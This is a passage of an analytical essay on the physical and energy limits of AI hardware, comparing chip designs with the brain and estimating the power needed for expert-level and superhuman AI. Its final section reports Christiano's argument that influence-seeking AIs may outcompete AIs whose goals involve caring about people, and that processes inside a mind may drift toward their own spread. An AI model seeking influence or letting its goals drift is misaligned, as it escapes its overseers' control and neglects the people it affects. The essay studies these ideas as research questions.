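**Capacitance.** The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its capacitance, which has stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Each way of lowering it has a drawback. Thinner wires have more resistance, which delays the signal. Better insulating materials could lower capacitance by a factor of four at most and tend to be too brittle for chipmaking. Spacing the wires further apart makes the chip bigger, so signals take longer to cross it, and even light travels only 16 centimetres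 per cycle of the H100's clock. The low end of the range assumes that engineers somehow achieve a tenfold reduction.

Ho and colleagues infer from the H100's power consumption that it has about 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor that switches, roughly five times the spacing between transistor gates. They assume this ratio will hold as transistors shrink. The industry expects a gate spacing of 38 nanometres by 2037, which would give 190 nanometres of wire. In the most optimistic case, the gate spacing is 2.5 nanometres, about five times the size of silicon's repeating crystal unit, which would give 12.5 nanometres of wire.

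Lowering a chip's voltage from 0.6 to 0.1 volts cuts the energy lost in the wires by a factor of 36. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but it would pass only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the gain. Some engineers have found that energy use is lowest at about 0.2 volts, while others think practical chips need at least 0.5.

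The model leaves out leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they aren't switching. 80 billion transistors of an older design would lose about 520 watts to leakage, nearly as much as the H100's whole power supply. Newer designs, which wrap the gate around a raised fin of silicon, cut this loss to about a hundredth of a watt.

Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew a random value from each range and combined them. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. The range within one standard deviation of the mean is about 9 × 10¹⁴ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

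The published range for wires alone appears to contain an arithmetic error. Its limits, 1.5 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, are what the formula gives if the voltage isn't squared. With the voltage squared, the range is 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. It isn't clear whether the simulation contains the same error. Putting the middle of every range into the correct formula gives about 9 × 10¹⁵, twice the published mean. Some difference is expected even without an error, because each draw adds two energies and the larger one dominates, which lowers the average efficiency. Either way, a factor of two is well within the stated uncertainty.

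A bigger reservation is that Ho and colleagues count only the wire lengths within the arithmetic unit and leave out the longer trips to memory, which use much of the energy in today's chips. Their result is best read as a ceiling on peak efficiency, and sustained efficiency would presumably be some way below it.

### How much of the 200-fold improvement is left

To compare their ceiling with the H100, Ho and colleagues converted it from 4-bit to 16-bit precision. Multiplying numbers with four times as many bits takes about 16 times as much work, so the ceiling falls to 2.9 × 10¹⁴, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². They conclude that progress has a 50% chance of stopping before that point. In a shorter summary, they put the room for improvement at 50- to 1,000-fold, which matches one standard deviation either side of the 207-fold estimate.

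It would be easy to think that most of this room has already gone. Rubin's 4-bit efficiency is 11 times the H100's 16-bit efficiency, which seems to leave a factor of only 19. But the ceiling for 4-bit arithmetic is also 16 times higher. At equal precision, the figures for individual chips are:

| Precision | Ceiling (FLOP per joule) | H100 | Rubin | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.7 × 10¹² | 170-fold |
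| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10¹² | 7.6 × 10¹² | 150-fold |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | not supported | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 310-fold |

Four years of progress have narrowed the gap to the ceiling by a factor of 1.2 at 16 bits and 2.6 at 8 bits. Chips have the most room to improve at 4 bits because they gain less from low precision than the multiplication rule predicts. By that rule, Rubin should be four times as efficient at 4 bits as at 8, but its rate only doubles. One likely reason is that halving the number of bits only halves the energy needed to move them. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, CMOS chips will reach the ceiling in 20 to 22 years, though progress will probably slow as they approach it.

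At 4 bits, the CMOS ceiling is about 100 times the central estimate for the brain, and at 16 bits about six times. The top of the brain's range, 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, is slightly above the 4-bit ceiling. So CMOS will probably overtake the brain in operations per joule, but if Carlsmith's highest figure is right, it may never do so by much. At the Landauer limit, a 4-bit operation that erases about five bits could run at 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, 15,000 times the 4-bit CMOS ceiling.

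Ho and colleagues' model of CMOS covers only digital chips that store information as charge, keep memory separate from processing, and lose their switching energy as heat. Several groups are building hardware that lacks one or more of these features.

### Reversible chips

A reversible chip can avoid both erasing information and throwing away the energy in its signals. The second saving matters far more at present, because a transistor and its wire use thousands of times the Landauer energy. When a conventional chip connects a wire to a fixed voltage, current rushes in and much of the energy turns into heat. If the supply voltage rises slowly instead, the loss is roughly

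*heat ≈ CV² × RC/t*

where *C* is the wire's capacitance, *R* the resistance in its path and *t* the time the rise takes. Making the rise ten times slower cuts the heat by a factor of ten. Engineers call this *adiabatic* switching. The supply has to take the charge back afterwards, usually with a resonant circuit in which energy swings back and forth as it does in a pendulum, and any loss in that circuit counts against the saving.

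Michael Frank, who worked on reversible computing for decades at universities and at Sandia National Laboratories, has joined Vaire Computing, a start-up that wants to sell reversible chips. In 2025 Vaire reported that its first test chip, made with an ordinary 22-nanometre CMOS process, recovered more energy than the recovery used. The net saving in its test circuits was less than a factor of two. Frank estimates that the approach could eventually yield a saving of up to 4,000-fold, but Vaire expected that to take 10 to 15 years. The test chip shows that energy recovery can work on mass-produced silicon, but its circuits were simple, so it is little evidence of whether a full processor could do the same.

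Cost is also an obstacle. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Suppose an adiabatic version cost the same, ran at a tenth of the speed and used a tenth of the energy per operation. Matching one H100 would take ten of these chips, which would cost an extra $270,000 and save $2,700 of electricity. Much of an H100's price is profit, but even at a manufacturing cost of $3,000 per chip, the extra hardware would cost ten times as much as the electricity it saved. Slow, efficient chips make sense only if chips become far cheaper relative to power, or if a site can't get more power.

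### Superconducting logic

Superconducting circuits work at a few degrees above absolute zero, where their wires have practically no resistance. Instead of transistors, they use Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers between two superconductors and can switch in a few trillionths of a second. These circuits avoid most of the wire losses in the model of Ho and colleagues, but they need a refrigerator.

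In 2021, a team at Yokohama National University described one of the most efficient examples, a simple 4-bit processor it had built with about 20,000 junctions. The design combines superconductors with adiabatic switching, and each junction uses about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation at 4.2 kelvin. That is half the Landauer energy at room temperature, but about 35 times the Landauer energy at 4.2 kelvin. An ideal refrigerator would need about 70 joules to remove each joule of heat, and engineers often assume a real one needs 1,000. At 1,000, the total with cooling is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per junction per operation.

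This is about 70 times less than the 10⁻¹⁶ joules used by the most efficient gates in ordinary chips, close to the team's own estimate of an 80-fold advantage. It is slightly more than the top of Ho and colleagues' range for a future transistor. So the junctions use less energy than today's transistors, but their only advantage over the best possible ones might be saving energy in the wires.

Scale is the main problem. Josephson junctions are far larger than transistors, and superconducting memory is bulky. NVIDIA fits 336 billion transistors into one Rubin package, over ten million times the number of junctions in the Yokohama processor. Snowcap Compute, a start-up that announced its funding in 2025, said its superconducting AI chips were designed to deliver about 25 times the performance per watt of current ones, even after counting the energy used for cooling. The company planned its first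 basic chip for the end of 2026.

### Analog and in-memory computing

A third approach reduces the energy needed to fetch weights. An *in-memory* chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. Applying an input as a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, which represents the input multiplied by the weight. Joining many devices to one wire adds their currents. A grid of these devices can multiply a list of inputs by a table of weights in one step, without moving the weights.

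The savings shrink once the rest of the chip is included. The inputs and outputs are usually digital, so the chip needs converters to turn them into voltages and back, and the converters can use more energy than the grid. Analog operations are also noisy, and each extra bit of precision multiplies their energy use by about four, as with Cannell's synapses, so the approach is best suited to low-precision arithmetic.

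IBM published measurements from a complete chip of this kind in 2023. It had 64 grids of phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline. With 8-bit inputs and outputs, the chip achieved up to 9.8 × 10¹² operations per joule, compared with Rubin's 8-bit peak of 7.6 × 10¹². IBM used an older, 14-nanometre process, so a version made with a newer one should be more efficient, but the chip's weights were less precise than 8 bits. On measured results, analog chips are about as efficient as the best digital ones.

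In 2025 researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge demonstrated a computer that multiplies with light and adds with analog electronics, and projected that a mature version would perform 5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per joule. This would be about 65 times Rubin's efficiency and just under half the 8-bit CMOS ceiling. The machine they built held only a few hundred weights, whereas a large language model has hundreds of billions. Such a small demonstration doesn't test the main difficulty with analog hardware, which has always been keeping the converters and the noise under control as the system grows.

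### Chips that use thermal noise

Conventional chips use energy to suppress thermal noise, and use more energy to generate random numbers when a program needs them. Some AI methods need many random numbers. Image generators, for example, start with random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. Two start-ups, Extropic and Normal Computing, are building chips that take randomness directly from the motion of electrons.

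Extropic's basic circuit produces an output that switches randomly between 0 and 1, and a control voltage sets the fraction of time it spends at each. When engineers connect many of these circuits so that each influences its neighbours, the network moves randomly through patterns of 0s and 1s, producing the likelier ones more often. A program can then read a pattern as a random sample. In October 2025 Extropic estimated that a chip of this design could match a graphics processor on a simple image-generation task using about 1/10,000 of the energy.

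Extropic had measured its individual random circuits, but the 10,000-fold figure came from simulating a larger chip. The task was generating small greyscale pictures of clothing, which is very easy by current standards and does not use a large graphics processor efficiently. The results give some reason to think that noise-driven chips could be very efficient at sampling, but little evidence yet about tasks such as running a language model.

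Normal Computing has measured a complete device, though a very small one. Its researchers connected eight electrical oscillators on a circuit board and drove them with noise resembling thermal noise. The strengths of the connections represented an 8-by-8 matrix, and the way the voltages fluctuated together gave its inverse. Inverting a matrix is common in statistics and takes a lot of computation. The team published the results in 2025, and the errors fell as the device ran for longer. That year the company also sent the finished design of its first silicon chip, CN101, for manufacture. The company's long-term goal is up to 1,000 times the energy efficiency of conventional hardware on suitable tasks.

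Such chips are hard to place on the FLOP-per-joule scale because they perform no floating-point operations. We can only compare their energy use with a conventional chip's on a given task, so a large saving on sampling doesn't raise the maximum efficiency of computing in general.

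## Do energy limits bind at the capability levels at issue in AI risk?

Energy doesn't prevent anyone from running an AI with the abilities of one human expert, or of a million experts working together. An AI that could outthink all of humanity at once might need more power than the world now uses, if it ran on 2026 hardware and needed as much computation as everyone's brains combined. Better conventional chips could eventually cut that to about twice the power used by today's data centres.

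These three levels come up in different arguments about AI risk. An AI equal to *one expert* matters mainly because people could misuse it or run many copies. *A million experts* would outnumber any company's research staff and could all work on one plan. An AI *beyond all of humanity* fits the most demanding definition of superintelligence. If energy limits ruled out one of these levels, the goals an AI at that level might have would hardly matter in practice.

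### The strongest case that energy binds

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan of the NeuroLinx Research Institute argue in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that a superintelligence built from present-day chips would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. Their equation multiplies four quantities:

*power = power of one brain × inefficiency of computers × number of people × margin of superiority*

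*12 W × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 = 7.8 × 10²⁴ W*

The inefficiency is the energy a computer needs for a given amount of thinking, divided by the energy a brain needs for the same amount. The number of people is the world population, because humans solve their hardest problems collectively. The margin is 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The answer is about 2% of the Sun's total output. Stiefel and Coggan also estimate that an AI that had to beat only one person, again by a factor of 3, would need about 10¹⁵ watts, some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. If they are right, energy rules out even the lowest of the three levels on today's kind of hardware. They don't think superintelligence is impossible in principle, but they expect it to need something much closer to biology, perhaps large organic molecules arranged to compute as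 cells do.

### Where the inefficiency factor comes from

Stiefel and Coggan's argument depends almost entirely on the factor of 2.7 × 10¹³, which they take from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. The project's supercomputer used 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons. A mouse brain has ten times that many neurons, and a human brain has a thousand times as many as a mouse brain. If power use grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a human brain would take 2.7 gigawatts (2.7 billion watts).

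Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸. The published figure of 9 × 10⁸ is four times too high. The supercomputer also needed over eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity, so the paper multiplies by 30,000. This step is reasonable, because a simulation that kept pace with a real brain would need about 30,000 times as much hardware. Correcting the division lowers the inefficiency factor to 6.8 × 10¹² and the final answer to 1.9 × 10²⁴ watts, which is still far more power than anyone could supply.

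More seriously, the factor measures how much energy a computer needs to reproduce brain tissue, which may be very different from how much it needs to do what the tissue does. The Blue Brain simulation calculates how individual cells behave, including some of their molecules. Suppose someone used a laptop to simulate the processor of an identical laptop, transistor by transistor. The simulation would use vastly more energy than the processor it imitated, and the same reasoning would wrongly conclude that the first laptop needs that much energy to do the second one's work.

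### Why Stiefel and Coggan reject shortcuts

Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist it must carry out the same amount of computation. A car is built differently from an ox, yet pulling a cart a given distance takes the same work from either. They think simple models leave out much of the brain's computation, because a neuron's output depends on its shape, ion channels, gene activity and internal molecular networks. Artificial neurons that add up their inputs and apply a simple function "will certainly not suffice". They allow that leaving out precise biological detail might save a factor of a thousand, which wouldn't be enough to make the project feasible.

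The ox example seems to count against Stiefel and Coggan. We can calculate the energy needed to pull a cart from the load, the friction and the distance, without studying how an ox's muscles contract. The equivalent for thinking would be to start from the task, but Stiefel and Coggan start from the workings of the brain. Thousands of molecules affect what a neuron does, but many of them keep the cell alive, and the effects of others may average out. To show that a mind has to track them all, someone would need evidence that intelligence disappears when a model omits them.

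Stiefel and Coggan partly settle the matter by definition. They hold that two systems are equally intelligent only if their computations are equally complex, and they reject success at navigating mazes or writing text as a sign of human-like intelligence. Under that definition, no efficient program could be a counterexample, whatever it could do. But the risk from an AI depends on what it can do, so a limit that applies only to systems that compute in about as much detail as a brain has little bearing on risk.

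In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more than the annual energy output of the United States. Coggan is an author of both papers, and the later one adds no new calculation and is more cautious. Chiel and colleagues say the result depends on what is currently known about the brain's computations, and that the brain's efficiency may remain unknown until someone defines a "BioFlop", a biological counterpart of the FLOP.

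Large minds could need disproportionately more energy than small ones. In chips built for dense arithmetic, where every artificial neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next, energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons. Brains have sparse connections, so their energy use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The faster growth in chips matters for a single enormous network, but a million experts could be a million copies of one network, and total energy use would then grow in proportion to the number of copies.

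### The same equation with a different brain figure

The equation is sound, and Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to put in other values. At the central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a brain, and the 10¹² FLOP per joule that 2026 hardware sustains, one brain-equivalent takes 1,000 watts. The corrected Blue Brain figure for one brain is about 80 billion times higher, mostly because the simulation implies that matching a human brain in real time takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, 400 million times the central estimate. Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs even 10²¹ FLOP/s. The remaining factor of about 200 comes from the older supercomputer, which performed only about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule.

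The table uses the same margin of 3 at every level. The middle column assumes a 200-fold improvement, roughly the most that conventional chips can still achieve, and that real workloads improve as much as peak ratings do. The ranges in brackets show the results if the brain's computing power is 100 times lower or higher than assumed.

| Level to beat | 2026 hardware | 200 times as efficient | Landauer limit |
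|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 3 kW (30 W to 300 kW) | 15 W (0.15 W to 1.5 kW) | 0.09 mW (0.0009 to 9 mW) |
| A million experts | 3 GW (30 MW to 300 GW) | 15 MW (150 kW to 1.5 GW) | 90 W (0.9 W to 9 kW) |
| All of humanity | 24,000 GW (240 to 2.4 million GW) | 120 GW (1.2 to 12,000 GW) | 0.7 MW (7 kW to 70 MW) |

A machine operating at the Landauer limit could do three times as much computation as everyone alive combined on less than a megawatt, about the power used by a few hundred electric kettles. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but the bottom right-hand figure shows that thermodynamics is far from ruling out superintelligence.

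### Power stations and data centres

A single expert at 3 kilowatts uses about as much power as an electric heater. Even 300 kilowatts, the top of the range, is trivial for a company.

Sharma cites International Energy Agency figures that put the average power used by data centres at 47 gigawatts in 2024 and about 110 in 2030. A constant annual growth rate between those two would give about 60 gigawatts in 2026, so the 3 gigawatts needed for a million experts is about 5% of the total. Stargate, a consortium led by OpenAI and SoftBank, has announced a target of 10 gigawatts by 2029. If a brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, however, a million experts need 300 gigawatts. That is five times what all data centres use, though only 1.5% of world energy use, which averages about 2 × 10¹³ watts.

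The chips for a million experts probably exist already. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 16 million NVIDIA H100 processors. At 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would supply about 5 million brain-equivalents, compared with the 3 million in the table. But the chips belong to many owners, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s. Ownership may matter less as the total rises. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

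Energy does bind, for now, at the level of humanity as a whole. The central estimate on 2026 hardware is 2.4 × 10¹³ watts, slightly more than the world's total energy use, including transport and heating. Energy would stop binding well before chips reached their limits. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, the requirement would fall to about 5% of present world energy use in 12 years. With the full 200-fold improvement, it would be 120 gigawatts, close to the projected power use of data centres in 2030.

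An AI may also need to outperform far fewer than eight billion people. People use their brains mostly to run their own lives, and much of their thinking repeats what someone else has thought. If about one person in a thousand does research full time, an AI that had to outperform only the researchers would need 24 gigawatts on 2026 hardware. Stiefel and Coggan themselves say that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one.

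### Waste heat

All the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, so the Earth's ability to shed heat sets another limit. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, predict that if computation keeps growing exponentially, this will become the main bottleneck on AI within decades, ahead of data and money. They distinguish between sources of energy. Fossil and nuclear fuels add heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up, whereas solar and wind power only redirect energy that was going to become heat anyway. (Dark panels on pale ground do absorb some extra sunlight.)

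Zhu and Zhu don't put a number on the limit, but a rough estimate is simple. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in all. Running the AI that beats all of humanity on 2026 hardware would add 0.05 watts of heat per square metre if none of its power came from the Sun or wind. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap more than 3 watts per square metre. A self-imposed cap on added heat of 1 watt per square metre would allow 5 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 20 times what that AI needs.

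Heat would limit AI if the brain's computing power were at the top of its estimated range and hardware never improved. The AI would then release nearly 5 watts of heat per square metre and warm the planet more than greenhouse gases have so far. Zhu and Zhu also warn that ecosystems can absorb stress for a long time, then collapse suddenly, so the safe limit could be lower than a simple calculation would give. They discuss moving computers into orbit, where heat can escape only as radiation. Cooling a million AI experts there would take about 6.5 square kilometres of ideal radiators at room temperature.

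### How much more computation could there be?

The calculations so far assume that an AI needs as much computation as the brains it competes with. Better software could reduce that amount, and more computation could produce abilities that no group of people has. Both possibilities depend on how far effective compute, which combines hardware with software, can grow.

Forethought estimates the remaining room in three parts:

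- software: about 12 orders of magnitude
- chip technology: about 6, if chips approach the Landauer limit
- chip production: about 5 using energy captured on Earth, or 14 using the Sun's entire output

These add up to 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 in the solar system. The totals are physical upper limits on progress, and Forethought says diminishing returns or regulation could stop it much earlier.

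The software estimate is the largest of the three Earth-based parts and the weakest. It starts from the 10²⁴ operations that a brain performs in about 30 years of learning. Forethought guessed in March 2025 that GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10²⁹ operations to train. If one of those operations counts the same as one of the brain's, training would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders for improvements on the brain itself, because people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study and must share ideas through language, and because evolution found the brain's design by blind search. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

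The guess of 10²⁹ now looks far too high for many leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Starting from 10²⁶, Forethought's method gives 6 to 12 orders of magnitude of remaining room, with 9 in the middle. Some of this reduction may be progress that has already happened. If the models of 2026 are as capable as Forethought expected GPT-6 to be, better software has delivered about three of the original 12 orders.

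The allowance of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for beating the brain is a judgement, and its two ends differ by a factor of a million. The figure of 10²⁴ also leaves out evolution, which gave the brain its structure before it learned anything. Engineers might need far more computation to rediscover that structure by trial and error, though they would only have to do so once.

These parts may not simply add together, because many software improvements help only when there is a lot of hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 for a small training run but by a factor of 4 for a huge one. If most improvements are like that, better software can't deliver its full 12 orders of magnitude while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Davidson thinks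 the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which is too short a time for scale to change much. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

The estimate for chip production assumes that AI's share of world electricity can rise a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth can raise the economy's total energy supply 3,000-fold. The second assumption is very generous, because 3,000 times present world energy use is 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, half of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Covering all land with 25%-efficient solar panels would produce only about a tenth of the required power.

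Effective compute can still grow a great deal under more cautious assumptions. If software can improve by 6 orders of magnitude, conventional chips by 2, and AI's share of existing electricity by another 2, effective compute can grow by 10 orders of magnitude. Even if no algorithm ever learns more efficiently than a brain, it can grow by 6.

### The argument from diminishing returns

Room for more computation matters little if extra computation soon stops being useful. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that linear progress in any mature field takes exponentially growing resources. One reason is physical. Resources take up space, so they become harder to bring together as they grow. Another is that new ideas in a field mostly refine older ones, and each refinement adds less. In its simplest form the claim is

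*capability = a × log₁₀(resources) + a constant*

so that every tenfold increase in resources buys the same improvement, *a*.

This formula is by itself compatible with a large amount of headroom, since ten more orders of magnitude would still allow ten more steps. The important questions are how much each step is worth and how quickly anyone can get the resources for the next one. Dettmers concluded in December 2025 that one or perhaps two years of scaling remained before further improvement became physically infeasible. In his account, graphics processors used to improve exponentially, which offset the exponential growth in resource needs and kept costs roughly linear. He says their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

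He is right that most recent efficiency gains came from using fewer bits. He also stresses that moving data has become the main difficulty, which is a reason to expect real workloads to gain less than 200-fold.

Energy won't limit training runs within one or two years. Sharma calculates that a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations uses 83 gigawatt-hours. The world uses about two million times that much energy in a year, so a run 20,000 times as large would use 1% of the yearly total. Sharma finds that the largest training runs grow about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, they would take eight years to reach 1%, even if chips never became more efficient. Money or factory capacity could run out sooner. As of October 2026, sales of AI computing power were still growing as fast as they had since 2024, so neither had run out yet.

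Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises Dan Fu's reply to the hardware argument. Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level chip software, pointed out that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that the share is often below 10% when finished models answer users. He added that models lag behind hardware, because the newest ones had been trained on older chips. Full use of the hardware would speed up training fivefold at most, and no real system achieves it. Fu therefore identifies roughly one extra order of magnitude, which would delay Dettmers's limit but doesn't refute diminishing returns. Fu and Dettmers debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). A reader of Dettmers's essay pointed out that it doesn't discuss analog hardware, which might avoid much of the data movement.

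Dettmers extends the argument to superintelligence, which he thinks would fill gaps in what AI can do but wouldn't extend the frontier, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is already close to the physical optimum. He also says humans have reached an energy limit on intelligence, since a pregnant woman couldn't feed a fetus with a larger brain. That limit comes from human digestion and doesn't apply to a data centre, which can draw tens of millions of times as much power as a brain.

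The claim about software fits the evidence less well. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, though he still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Algorithmic progress includes better data and training methods, so the transformer could be near its optimum while software as a whole keeps improving. Kaplan also notes that measurements of how well a model predicts text, which it learns to do in the first stage of training, called pretraining, don't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Someone who looked only at pretraining could mistake diminishing returns there for diminishing returns overall.

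Overall progress was speeding up when Dettmers wrote. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index, and the best score on it rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The increase came around when companies began training models to reason at length. Returns per year therefore hadn't begun to shrink, though this doesn't disprove the formula, because spending on AI was rising exponentially.

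### What 10²⁶ operations have bought

The best evidence about how much computation AI needs is what it already does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Its AI agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, but these systems are doing long stretches of skilled work in a demanding field.

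At 10¹² FLOP per joule, training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes 10¹⁴ joules, or 28 gigawatt-hours. By Stiefel and Coggan's equation, that much energy would let a computer do a third of a second of one person's thinking, or just over a second after correcting an error in their division. If writing software doesn't count as intelligence in their sense, then their limit doesn't constrain an AI's ability to write software, and there is little reason to expect it to constrain planning or scientific research either.

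backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that the figure of 10²⁶ includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models took considerably less. In a comment, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan wrote of "most" Claude models, so the largest may have taken more. backslashN worries about what the low figure means for international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres, because a small project is harder to detect. Spread over three months, 28 gigawatt-hours averages only 13 megawatts.

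Training the model still takes over 5,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in 30 years (about 5 megawatt-hours), and perhaps three times that if the arithmetic is at 16-bit precision. The gap in the number of operations is smaller, 10²⁶ for the training against 10²⁴ for the brain, and it disappears if the brain's computing power is at the top of the estimated range.

But raising a person takes much more energy than running the brain alone. World energy use averages 2,500 watts per person for all purposes, or about 660 megawatt-hours over 30 years, so the energy that trains one model would raise about 42 people to the age of 30. Each person has to learn separately, but a company can copy a trained model as often as its hardware allows. Divided among a million copies, the training energy is 28 kilowatt-hours per copy, about what a brain uses in two months.

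## Which objections to the orthogonality thesis rest on limited resources?

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that certain goals take too much computation to pursue. Others argue that a mind with limited computation can't keep its values separate from its beliefs. Both objections imply that particular goals require extra resources. Two other arguments from limited resources concern how minds are built. Jacob Cannell claims that physics pushes efficient minds towards one design, and a group of cognitive scientists claims to have proved that nobody can feasibly produce a humanlike mind by machine learning.

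### Goals that are expensive to evaluate

Yudkowsky's thesis covers only tractable goals, and goals can be intractable for different reasons. Arbital gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which is self-contradictory. Making the universe's SHA-512 hash equal zero is consistent, but an agent couldn't tell whether it had succeeded. To check, it would need to store a complete description of the universe, including its own memory, and no memory can hold all of that. The agent couldn't measure partial progress either, because changing one bit of the input unpredictably changes about half of the output bits.

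Most difficult goals are much less extreme. Consider an agent that predicts the outcome of each possible plan and then scores it. If a prediction takes *p* operations and a score takes *s*, the agent's overhead, compared with an agent whose scoring is practically free, is

*k = (p + s) ÷ p = 1 + s/p*

Counting the paperclips in a predicted outcome is cheap. Judging how well everyone's life goes in that outcome might take as much computation as the prediction itself, which would make *k* equal to 2. If it took a thousand times as much, *k* would be about 1,000. A critic can turn this into an objection:

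1. A capable agent has to compare many plans, so it has to apply its goal many times.
2. Some goals take far more computation to apply than others, even roughly.
3. With a fixed amount of computation, an agent with an expensive goal can compare fewer plans.
4. So it will be less capable than an agent with a cheap goal and the same resources.

Goals that depend on complicated or hidden facts take extra computation to pursue. Even the strong form of Yudkowsky's thesis allows for this, since people would have to do the same calculation if aliens paid them to improve everyone's life.

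### Minds too simple for their goals

Bostrom noted that a very simple mind may lack the memory or processing power for a complex goal. A chip with two kilobytes of memory can store about a page of text, so it can't have a goal that takes ten pages to specify. Complex goals need more memory and processing power, but this matters less as minds get larger.

Bostrom mentions a different problem for minds that can modify themselves. An intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, because achieving this goal would destroy its intelligence. The problem arises even if the goal takes little computation to pursue.

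### The effort of keeping a mind on its goal

In the comments on the Arbital article, Christiano tentatively suggested several ways in which having one goal rather than another might put even a very capable mind at a disadvantage.

Some processes inside a powerful mind might start to promote their own spread at the expense of the mind's overall goal. Suppressing them would take constant effort. A mind that only wanted to expand its influence could put less effort into this and let its character change as these processes compete. Some useful learning methods may also naturally optimise what a system senses, such as a reward signal. Redirecting them towards something in the outside world might use up a constant fraction of the mind's resources.

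Christiano also doubted that a huge mind could keep its goal in one small part of itself. If the mind had a memory of 10¹⁵ bits and gave a billionth of its storage and internal communication to the goal, the goal would get a million bits of memory, or about 125 kilobytes. Such a small share would limit how fine-grained the decisions the goal could inform would be, and a more complex goal would need a larger share.

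Complex goals and goals about the outside world would require these extra resources. Christiano thought that orthogonality was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, and that most plausible failures of the thesis would therefore be bad news. If caring about people takes extra computation and seeking influence doesn't, then influence-seeking AIs have an advantage.

He also estimated how much a small handicap would matter in a race between two AI projects. If each project's productivity varies randomly by about a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of winning. He called that kind of loss regrettable but far from catastrophic. He worried more that people would mistake an approach that is 0.0001% as effective as its rivals for one that is 10% as effective.

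### The price of accepting any goal

The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* summarises a different objection, from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. A system that faces similar problems repeatedly can work out many answers in advance and reuse them, as a child who has memorised the multiplication tables no longer has to add. A system that must be ready for any goal is less able to rely on stored answers. Millidge connects this to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method does better than every other across all possible problems. He concludes that full generality takes too many resources to be practical, so real systems will give up some of it for efficiency.

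On this argument, an agent needs extra resources to be able to switch between goals, not to pursue any particular goal. A machine specialised in making paperclips could be as efficient as one specialised in curing diseases, if the two jobs were equally regular. Bostrom's thesis doesn't require a single agent that could take on every goal.

### Limited reasoners

Critics who argue from bounded rationality go further and question whether a mind has separate beliefs and goals. They think an agent's values change as it becomes more capable, but they don't expect all capable agents to end up with the same values.

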